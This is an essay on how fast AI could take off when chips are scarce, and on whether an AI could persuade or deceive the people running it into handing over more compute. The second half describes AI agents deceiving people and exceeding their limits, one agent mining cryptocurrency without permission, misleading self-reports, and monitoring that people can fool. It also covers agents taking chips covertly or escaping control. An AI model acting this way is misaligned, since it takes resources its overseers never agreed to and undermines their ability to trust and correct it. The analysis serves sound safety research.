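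2. Work out the speed. The effective compute in the largest training run equals the quality of the software, times the number of FLOP a dollar buys, times the dollars spent.
3. Start with human effort alone. Effective compute grows about fivefold a year at first. Once the largest run can't take a bigger share of the world's AI chips, growth falls to about 2.5-fold. At the average speed, takeoff lasts about 8 years.
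4. Add the feedback loops. A more detailed simulation includes extra bottlenecks, which lengthen takeoff to about 12 years. It then adds AI's own contribution to software, hardware and economic growth, which shortens takeoff to about 5.
5. Allow for uncertainty. Davidson ran many simulations with inputs drawn from the ranges he found plausible. The median takeoff lasted about 3 years, with a tenth of the results below 0.8 years and a tenth above 12.5.

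The median in the last step is lower partly because AGI may be fairly easy to train, which would limit the distance. AI research may also be easier to automate than the rest of the economy.

The third step shows how much a rising share of the world's chips contributes. While the share is rising, effective compute grows twice as fast as it does afterwards. Many of the simulated takeoffs that lasted less than a year had both a short distance to cover and plenty of room to increase that share. A developer that already had most of the world's chips couldn't speed up in this way.

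Hardware delays could also be longer than Davidson assumed. A reader suggested that big improvements in chips might require new factories to make the chipmaking machines as well as the chips. Davidson agreed and added that longer delays would make software more important relative to hardware.

In 2023, Davidson's model gave a median date of 2043 for AGI. Compute and algorithms have both improved faster than he expected, and with newer data the model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

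### Simulations with no new chips

Davidson and Houlden later studied the software loop by itself in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Their simulations begin when AI takes over all the research at an AI company, which gets no more chips after that. The AI replaces each researcher with 30 equally capable copies that think 30 times as fast, which increases research labour 900-fold.

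Davidson and Houlden estimate about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would happen in one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. A year of progress here means what AI developers recently achieved in a year through better software and more chips combined. They assume that each contributed half, so three years of progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software improvements.

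The results depend on four uncertain inputs.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| Returns to research (progress accelerates above 1) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Possible progress before software reaches its limits, at recent rates | 6 years | 11 years | 16 years |
| Gain in pace from doubling the number of researchers | 11% | 23% | 52% |

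If the initial eightfold speed-up in software progress lasted a year, it would produce four years of AI progress, so fitting three years of progress into one only requires that the pace doesn't fall too much. Fitting ten years into one requires software progress to average 20 times its earlier pace, and most simulations don't reach that unless progress keeps accelerating.

Davidson and Houlden describe their median of 8 as conservative. They cite a survey of five AI researchers, whose answers imply that software progress would become 10 or 28 times as fast, depending on how the question was worded. They chose a lower figure because weaker AI systems would probably have found some of the easy improvements already.

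Their estimate of the returns to research is less secure. They started with 1.4, from computer vision, and raised it to 4 because better software also makes AI more capable and because developers keep improving models after pretraining. They then lowered it to 1.7 because a fixed stock of chips would limit experiments and rule out finding algorithms suited to larger amounts of hardware. Finally, they lowered it to 1.2 because ideas get harder to find. If you leave out the increases but keep the reductions for fixed hardware, the returns are only about 0.6, and progress slows after the initial speed-up.

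The simulations also assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and compute, so a shortage of compute never caps the pace of progress. Epoch AI's ceiling would keep software progress just under six times its recent pace. Three years of AI progress in one year would then be barely out of reach, however many AI researchers the company had. The 60% figure can't settle the dispute about compute bottlenecks, because the simulations behind it assume the more optimistic answer.

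Retraining makes little difference to these results if developers shorten their training runs as progress speeds up. A lack of good data might matter more. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that AI companies now use human experts to help improve their data, but these experts won't be able to help once AI is better than they are. AI would then have to produce better data than any that exists. Forethought expects this to slow an intelligence explosion but not stop it, because reinforcement learning can already produce data of superhuman quality.

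Other assumptions could make the estimates too high or too low. The simulations leave out pauses to check whether the next model is safe, which would slow progress. They also leave out the new chips that real companies would keep getting, which would speed it up. Davidson and Houlden say they have little faith in the specific numbers.

### The AI Futures Project's model

The AI Futures Project thinks the outcome depends mostly on research taste, which means skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In its model, AI first automates coding, then matches the best human researchers' taste, and finally improves itself without human help. Faster coding helps less and less, because the developer doesn't have enough chips to run all the experiments it can program. The fastest takeoffs happen when AI's taste improves so quickly that it keeps learning more from the same number of experiments.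 In other simulations, the rapid progress slows down, and AI doesn't reach superintelligence until more compute is available.

Eli Lifland thinks the hardware loops might make a difference within a year of fully automated coding, but he expects them to matter much more over three years. With his inputs in December 2025, the model gave a 26% chance of superintelligence within one year of fully automated coding and a 43% chance within three. The model leaves out AI's effects on chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Largely for that reason, Lifland raised his own forecasts to 30% for one year and 60% for three.

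The latest version, described in the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), simulates the leading developer's training runs, which makes its predicted takeoff somewhat slower. It still leaves out the hardware loops, and one of the project's forecasters thinks including them would make takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely.

The new version also uses estimates of how much AI already speeds up programmers. A METR study found that programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, though METR thought this was too low. Anthropic employees surveyed in April 2026 estimated a speed-up of 4 times on average. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, assumes a speed-up of 2 and expects the part above 1 to double every five months. He thinks AI could replace a company's programmers when the speed-up reaches about 20, which would take about 21 months at that rate.

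These forecasts are sensitive to their inputs. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that changing one input in the earlier version could move its date for automated coding from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has 8 inputs instead of 33, so it is easier to understand but leaves out more factors that might matter.

### Could very powerful AI arrive before many more chips?

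In early 2025, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considered whether AI capable of taking over the world could arrive before a massive expansion of chip production, which he defined as TSMC producing more than ten times as much computing power as it otherwise would have. Assuming that AI surpasses top human experts before 2040, he gave a 75% chance that AI capable of takeover could be built without this expansion, and about a 60% chance that it would be.

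One commenter saw no reason for algorithms to start pulling far ahead of hardware and spending just as AI became dangerous. In the past, all three had advanced together, and chip production had always grown more slowly than algorithms improved. If progress needs all three, it should slow down when chip growth does.

Greenblatt replied that the historical trend was misleading. AI companies had been increasing their hardware three- to fourfold a year, but chip factories hadn't grown nearly that fast. The companies had taken a rising share of the factories' output, and he calculated that AI would need more than all of TSMC's production by 2027 if this continued. (Memory turned out to be the tighter limit.)

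This reply explains why slow factory growth hadn't held AI back, but it also gives the commenter a reason to expect a slowdown. Greenblatt accepted that if very powerful AI didn't arrive before about 2040, AI's economic value would first grow more slowly for a long period. He thought software might bring very powerful AI sooner.

The two sides could test that with some rough numbers. Greenblatt estimated that algorithms were becoming about 3.5 times as efficient each year, while companies' compute grew 4-fold and their research labour grew 1.6-fold. He also guessed that researchers would work 2.5 times more slowly with a tenth of the compute, which gives compute a weight of 0.4 and labour 0.6. Another commenter used these figures to work out whether progress would accelerate on a fixed stock of chips:

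- Total research input grows by 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3-fold a year.
- Algorithms improve faster than that, by a ratio of ln(3.5)/ln(2.3), or about 1.5.
- With compute fixed, only labour's share counts, so the result is 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9.

Progress accelerates only if the result is above 1, so with these numbers it would slow slightly. If algorithms improved 4-fold a year, the result would be 0.99.

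Greenblatt agreed that this calculation was better than his original one, but said it didn't convert better algorithms into extra research labour. He had first assumed that doubling algorithmic efficiency was equivalent to about one doubling of labour, but Davidson had persuaded him that it was probably equivalent to about two, because better algorithms also make each AI researcher smarter. That would raise the result from 0.9 to about 1.8. Davidson had also given him reasons for a lower estimate, such as the lack of new hardware scales to explore. After the discussion, Greenblatt raised his probability that a software-only explosion is feasible from about 50% to perhaps 60%.

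The commenter is right about the past, but the same may not hold once AI does the research. Research labour used to grow only as fast as companies could hire people. If software improvements increase the supply of capable researchers, hiring no longer sets that limit. Whether this offsets slower chip growth depends mainly on how much more researchers can achieve with the same experiments when they are smarter.

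### What happened in 2026

The year 2026 was an imperfect test of the argument that scarce chips slow AI down. Memory, packaging and advanced processor wafers were all in short supply, yet AI's abilities grew quickly. In October, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed earlier predictions and concluded that most forecasters had expected slower progress.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts within months. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid 2028. The project explained that agentic coding had progressed faster than it expected over the previous three to five months. It later assessed that AI progress was running at about 70 to 90% of the pace in its AI 2027 scenario.

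Chip supply can keep growing during a shortage, because a shortage means only that buyers want more chips than they can get at current prices. Epoch AI's figures show that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year. If it kept growing at that rate while demand grew fivefold a year from a point where supply was sufficient, buyers would have nearly seven times as much compute after two years, but only 27% of what they wanted. They would be running far larger projects than before despite the shortage.

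AI companies also had more money to spend on chips. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* notes that Anthropic's annualised revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years. Developers still had the chips they had bought before new ones became harder to get.

The following calculation shows how large an effect slower growth in chip supply would have. It uses Davidson's distance of a 10,000-fold increase in effective compute and assumes that software keeps improving fourfold a year.

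| Growth in compute each year | Growth in effective compute each year | Time to grow 10,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 12-fold | 3.7 years |
| 2-fold | 8-fold | 4.4 years |
| 1.5-fold | 6-fold | 5.1 years |
| none | 4-fold | 6.6 years |

Cutting growth from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would delay the result by less than a year and a half. The actual delay could be longer, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, or shorter if AI greatly sped up software progress.

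AI progressed quickly during the 2026 chip shortage, but that doesn't show that chips were unimportant, since it might have improved even faster with more of them. Leading developers were partly protected because they could outbid others for existing chips. Many of the year's models probably relied on hardware bought before the shortage was at its worst, so some of its effects may appear only later. The stock of chips also kept growing, so the year's events don't show what would happen if it stopped.

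### Four possible outcomes

The likely pace of progress depends on how well software can replace compute and how quickly a developer can reassign chips from other work. Both are matters of degree, but the table shows the extreme cases, assuming that chips are scarce and someone has just made an important breakthrough in AI.

| | A developer can reassign capacity quickly | A developer can't reassign capacity quickly |
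|---|---|---|
| Software can largely replace compute | Very fast. Extra chips allow an immediate jump, and better software then speeds up progress further. Several years of progress could fit into one, or even into a few months. | Fast, but with a slower start. The developer improves its software on the chips it has. Several years of progress could still fit into one, though retraining may hold it back at first. |
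| Software can't replace much compute | One jump, then slower progress. OpenAI could have increased its compute at most 7- to 10-fold by taking every working AI chip at the end of 2025. After such a jump, progress would depend on new chips. | Gradual. Progress follows the supply of new chips, and a worse shortage slows it down. It could still be quick if the supply doubles or triples every year. |

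## Whether an AI could persuade or deceive its operators into giving it more compute

An AI that could influence how a developer divides its existing chips among projects might gain a lot of compute during a shortage, without waiting for factories to make more. Its operators, the people and organisations that run it, might run more copies of it, let each copy work for longer, give its experiments more chips or train a larger successor.

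### Four routes to more compute

AIs most commonly get more compute by being useful. If a coding model earns its developer three dollars for every dollar of computing it uses, the developer will run as many copies as it can sell, whether or not the model requests more compute.

An AI can also argue honestly for more compute. A research agent might report the result of a small experiment accurately and recommend a run 100 times larger. Its operators would then have the right facts, but they may still choose a well-argued proposal over a better one that was poorly explained.

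The agent deceives its operators when it misrepresents the facts, for example by hiding a failed test or claiming an improvement that its own data contradict. Leaving out inconvenient results falls somewhere between honest persuasion and deception.

Finally, an AI could use chips without permission. Its success would depend mainly on computer security, whereas usefulness, persuasion and deception work only if people agree to give it chips.

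### Who decides at an AI company

OpenAI's executives have divided its GPUs among teams through a budget they review every quarter. Researchers who need more between reviews can ask for "flex" compute. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) describes how the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI smarter than people, fared under this system. When OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, it publicly promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years.

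Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20%, and that executives routinely refused its flex requests. Nobody had told the team how to calculate the promised amount. The promise could have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or very little until the fourth year. Most of these sources said the problem got worse after the team's co-leader, Ilya Sutskever, took part in the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman as chief executive. Without Sutskever, the team had nobody with enough influence to argue for its share. But one source said the team had been short of compute from the start.

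About 25 specialists couldn't get chips that executives wanted for other things, even though they had a public promise. An AI with a good argument might do no better. But a skilful advocate could succeed in a system where personal standing matters so much and nobody defines what a promise means.

An AI that works on the company's main business, such as the next language model, also starts with an advantage over one that works on something else. American Bazaar reported in 2026 that a senior OpenAI employee had "always felt like a second-class citizen to the main bets". Mark Chen, the company's chief research officer, said that foundational research still used most of its compute.

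Executives can judge a project by its revenue, its benchmark scores, the results of small experiments and the opinions of researchers they trust. An AI would find it hard to misrepresent revenue, because customers' payments show up in the company's accounts. Experimental results are easier to misrepresent, especially when the agent that ran an experiment also writes the report.

Many smaller decisions, such as how much one researcher spends on AI each day, probably never reach an executive. An agent might be able to get a longer run by convincing only the person it was working for. The same model may also be advising thousands of employees at once, so even a slight tendency to recommend longer runs could shift a lot of compute without any single request large enough to notice.

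### Would an AI try to get more compute?

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to acquire resources, because resources help with almost any goal. Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* in 2014. An AI that designs medicines and an AI that trades shares have little in common, but both could do better with more chips. Applied to compute, the argument has three steps:

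1. The AI has a goal, and it chooses actions according to how well they serve that goal.
2. More compute would let it think for longer, run more copies of itself or test more ideas, all of which would serve the goal.
3. It will therefore try to get more compute, unless the attempt would cost it more than the compute is worth.

The first step may not describe present systems well, because the same language model takes on a different goal for each user, and it's unclear whether it has any goal of its own that lasts beyond the task. The second step fails for small tasks, since an agent that can fix a bug in ten minutes gains nothing from a data centre. It may also fail when the operators would use the extra chips to train a successor, which might have different goals.

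The penalty in the third step could be severe. An AI that its operators catch lying may face retraining or shutdown, so a system that cared about its long-term goals might do better to ask for little extra compute and behave well. This incentive protects the operators only while they are likely to catch a lie.

An AI's goals can also include limits on how it pursues them. An accountant could take a client's money but doesn't, and developers try to train the same restraint into AI. Omohundro and Bostrom could accept this, because their argument is about what happens when nobody has successfully built in such limits. Together, the objections narrow the argument to capable AI systems with open-ended goals, but they don't refute it for those systems.

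A rival explanation doesn't assume that the model has long-term goals. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* argues that developers train models to be very aggressive about convincing people that they have solved the problems they get, by whatever means they find. If a hard task required more compute, a model trained this way might ask for it, or exaggerate its results to get it.

The two accounts predict different behaviour. If AI systems seek resources for their own sake, they should try to get compute even when their task doesn't need it, and to keep it afterwards. If training has taught them to succeed by any means, they should mostly try to get compute on hard tasks, and stop when the task ends.

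The evidence from early 2026 mostly fits the rival account. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR's definition of overstepping includes getting or using resources that an agent wasn't supposed to have. However, METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power.

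An AI seeking long-term power would have a reason to hide it, so the lack of known cases is weaker evidence that there are none than it would be for an ordinary fault. But METR found that agents were much worse at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering, which makes a long series of hidden attempts less likely.

An incident reported in Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* fits the resource argument better. Researchers affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba describe how their agent ROME tried to mine cryptocurrency during training, unprompted and without permission. Money can buy compute, so Omohundro's argument would lead you to expect this kind of behaviour. However, trial and error in training can also produce odd behaviour that serves no plan.

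The two explanations have similar consequences for someone dividing up a company's chips. Ambitious research projects involve many hard tasks, so under either explanation an agent working on such a project would have a motive to overstate its case.

### How persuasive AI is

The largest experiments on AI persuasion concern politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no such conversation.

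Talking to GPT-4o changed people's views 41% more than reading a 200-word message it had written. A month later, 36 to 42% of the effect remained.

Larger models were more persuasive, by about 1.6 points for every tenfold increase in training compute. The later stages of training made a bigger difference. Two versions of GPT-4o thought to be the same size differed by 3.5 points. The researchers also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most convincing. Using it to choose replies raised Llama 3.1 8B, which is small enough to run on a gaming card, from about 6 points to about 9, matching one of the GPT-4o versions.

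These numbers make one feedback loop look weak, in which an AI would persuade its operators to give it more compute, become more persuasive as a result, and then get still more. On this trend, a successor trained with 20 times as much compute would gain only about 2 points. The trend was also unreliable among models that leading companies had trained with their own methods.

Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. An AI that learned to win arguments this way could make false claims even if nobody asked it to lie.

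#### AI against debating champions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders, which the 2025 experiments hadn't done. It covered four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, were paid for about eight hours of research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

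| Persuader | Average change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 to 14 |

In the coaching, debaters spent two four-hour sessions practising against the AI that had beaten them. They could see how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the other person's mind and what the AI would have written instead. They used more facts afterwards, but their results improved only by a small amount that could have been due to chance. The best individual debater changed people's views by an estimated 9.9 points.

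AI seems to have won mainly by writing more. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human length and speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it only tied with the coached debaters.

The last experiment used real money. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to AI or to a professional canvasser. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

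The effects mostly faded. When participants in the political experiments rated their views again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision to give.

### From survey participants to people who guard a budget

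Compared with someone deciding what to do with a £1 bonus, an executive who controls billions of dollars' worth of chips knows more about the subject, can ask colleagues to check a claim, and gives up something more valuable by saying yes. Other teams want the same chips and will point out weaknesses in the proposal. They can also use AI to write their own arguments, which would cancel much of the first AI's advantage.

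Some evidence suggests that knowledge helps people resist AI persuasion, though it comes from members of the public. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. If the trend continued, experts might be harder to persuade, but a difference of 1.6 points gives little reason to think they'd be immune. AI researchers know far more about their field than the better-informed participants knew about British politics, so we can't tell from the data how far the trend would continue at their level of knowledge.

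Participants were also bad at noticing false claims. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were wrong. An expert would do better on a single claim, but an agent can produce a 50-page proposal in minutes, and a busy manager won't check every number in it. Managers may be most at risk when they assess work outside their own speciality.

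An AI's ability to persuade staff also depends on how people at the company communicate. Debaters tied with the AI when it was slowed down, which suggests that a spoken budget meeting would remove much of its advantage. But people prepare for meetings by reading, and AI may write more and more of what they read. Staff also exchange text with agents all day, in conversations much like those in the experiments but with no fixed end.

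An agent could partly make up for how quickly the effects of persuasion fade by repeating its case whenever an employee opened a chat window. The operators might also need to agree only once, because they couldn't recover three months of used computing time if they changed their minds at the next quarterly review. Likewise, the participants who gave to Save the Children had already given the money by the time the effect wore off.

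The experiments exaggerate the danger in one respect, because researchers told the AI to persuade people. The results therefore measure what it can do, not what it would do by itself. They also measure small shifts of opinion more often than decisions. The result closest to winning over a sceptical manager comes from people who initially opposed a position. After talking to AI, 48% of them supported the position, compared with 24 to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders.

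Judging by the experiments, AI can probably tip a close budget decision between two projects, particularly if people decide quickly from written material. The experiments give much less reason to believe that it could persuade a company to abandon its customers.

### Misleading reports without a plan to deceive

An AI can mislead its operators without trying to. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes giving AI models some of the research group's real tasks. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tested other models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A manager who trusted the report might have funded a larger study of a weakness the models didn't have.

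Overstated write-ups, like those in Owen and Bye's test of AI research, can arise in a similar way. Suppose a new training method has no effect, and scores vary between runs by chance, with a standard deviation of one point. A single run then has a 16% chance of beating the old method's average by at least a point. If an agent does ten runs and reports only the best, the chance rises to 82%. The operators will probably then give more compute to a useless method, even though the reported score is real.

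Choosing between many projects makes this worse. If a developer has 50 agents working on 50 ideas and gives more chips to the five with the best reports, it will tend to pick agents that got lucky or exaggerated their results. The chips go to agents that write misleading reports, even if every agent is doing what its training encouraged.

If a developer rewards agents whose proposals people approve, training will reinforce whatever wins approval, including inflated results. Over time, the agents could become very good at obtaining compute without ever having it as a goal.

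#### When AI judges the proposals

Operators who don't have time to read every report may ask an AI to compare them, but Epoch AI's later tests suggest that this is risky. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that models preferred their own output to better human work. None of the six models tested met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees.

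Even a small preference in an AI judge can change who gets the chips. Suppose a person's proposal deserves 80 points out of 100 and an AI's deserves 77. A judge that gives AI proposals five extra points will score the AI's at 82 and recommend it. No single decision would look strange, but over hundreds of them, compute would move steadily towards projects that AI had proposed.

Better models may not solve the problem. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater ability didn't reduce this bias and could increase it.

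Operators can protect themselves by independently repeating an agent's pilot experiment before approving a larger run. If the run is 100 times larger than the pilot, this check takes only 1% of the run's compute. It also takes an expert's time, and it works only when repeating an experiment can settle the question. A proposal based on a judgement about which research direction is most promising is much harder to check.

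#### Deliberate deception

An operator may be unable to tell a deliberately false report from an honest mistake. Repeating the experiment catches either one, and monitoring the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works may show which it was. METR found in early 2026 that companies' monitoring systems had caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and that people could fool or disable them.

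A lie told to get compute also works only for a limited time. If an agent claims that a large run will produce a much better model, people will test the model when the run ends. The agent might keep the chips for one or two quarters before the operators noticed that nothing had come of it. It could keep them for longer on a project with distant or vague goals, where failure is hard to tell from slow progress.

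### How much compute an AI could gain

Persuading or deceiving operators can only redirect chips that already exist, so the most compute an AI could gain depends on the share it starts with. A project that uses 5% of its developer's compute could get at most 20 times as much by taking over the rest. A developer with 1.7 million H100-equivalents, about what OpenAI had at the end of 2025, could get at most 12 times as much by taking over all 20 million in the world.

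To see how big these gains are, you can compare them with ordinary growth:

years of growth = ln(increase in compute) ÷ ln(growth per year)

OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year, faster than the world's total. The amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, and if that continues, the total stock will eventually grow at about the same rate (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The table uses both figures.

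| What the AI's operators or other owners agree to | Increase in compute | Years of growth at 4-fold a year | Years of growth at 2.5-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A project goes from 5% to 10% of the developer's compute | 2-fold | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| A project goes from 5% to 50% | 10-fold | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| A project goes from 5% to 100% | 20-fold | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| A developer goes from 1.7 million to 20 million H100-equivalents | 12-fold | 1.8 | 2.7 |
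| A project with 5% of that developer's compute gets every AI chip in the world | 235-fold | 3.9 | 6.0 |

Managers can double a project's share of compute at a quarterly review. The 10-fold increase would take roughly all the compute that OpenAI used for research and development in 2025, and every other research team would object. For the 20-fold increase, the company would also have to stop serving its customers. Nobody could make a change like that quietly, so an AI that relied on deception would have to deceive many people at once while they lost their own chips.

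Getting the rest of the world's chips is harder still, because some of their owners compete directly with the developer. The developer would also have to pay these owners, so an AI would need to persuade investors as well. The 12-fold figure is higher than the 7- to 10-fold limit for working chips because it includes chips still waiting to be installed.

These ceilings are low compared with the gaps some forecasters have in mind. A 20-fold gain covers only about a third of the 10,000-fold gap in Tom Davidson's takeoff model, measured in orders of magnitude. Better software would have to supply the rest, or the developer would have to wait for new chips.

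But reallocation can happen much faster than ordinary growth. If a project got two years' worth of growth in a week, it could run 20 times as many copies of an existing model almost immediately. A larger model would take longer, because the developer would still have to train it. The gain also happens only once. A project that already has half of its developer's compute can at most double its compute this way, however persuasive its AI becomes.

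An AI might also persuade people to order more chips, but factories couldn't deliver them quickly. In a shortage like the one in 2026, a company that ordered more would mostly take chips from other buyers.

### Taking compute without permission

An AI that acted without anyone's agreement could avoid some of these limits, but it would have to get past the company's security. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that agents inside leading AI companies could plausibly have started small operations without human knowledge or permission, but couldn't have made them very hard to shut down. In a July 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, models took unauthorised actions against real people outside the test, though AISI (2026) found that these actions caused no real-world harm.

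An AI outside its developer's control would have to find its own hardware. In 2024, METR saw no decisive barrier to such agents growing until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people.

The number of chips this would take depends on how efficient the agents are. At 25 copies per H100, as in the earlier example of a language model, a million copies would need 40,000 H100s, or 0.2% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. If each copy needed a whole H100, which has roughly the computing power of the brain by Joseph Carlsmith's central estimate, a million copies would need 5% of that stock.

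Safety researchers disagree about whether governments and companies could prevent this. Some think a larger operation would be easier to find, and that cutting off its chip supply would be fairly simple even if it had money. Others point out that a huge number of chips are already privately owned around the world, often with little control over who buys or rents them. One researcher thought such agents would be hard to eliminate, but expected the world to shut them out of most of the chip supply and their position to worsen as people handled new chips more carefully.

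An AI inside a leading company starts with much more compute. A project with 5% of OpenAI's compute at the end of 2025 would have had about 85,000 H100-equivalents, more than twice what a million of the less compute-intensive copies would need, and could have got more by asking.
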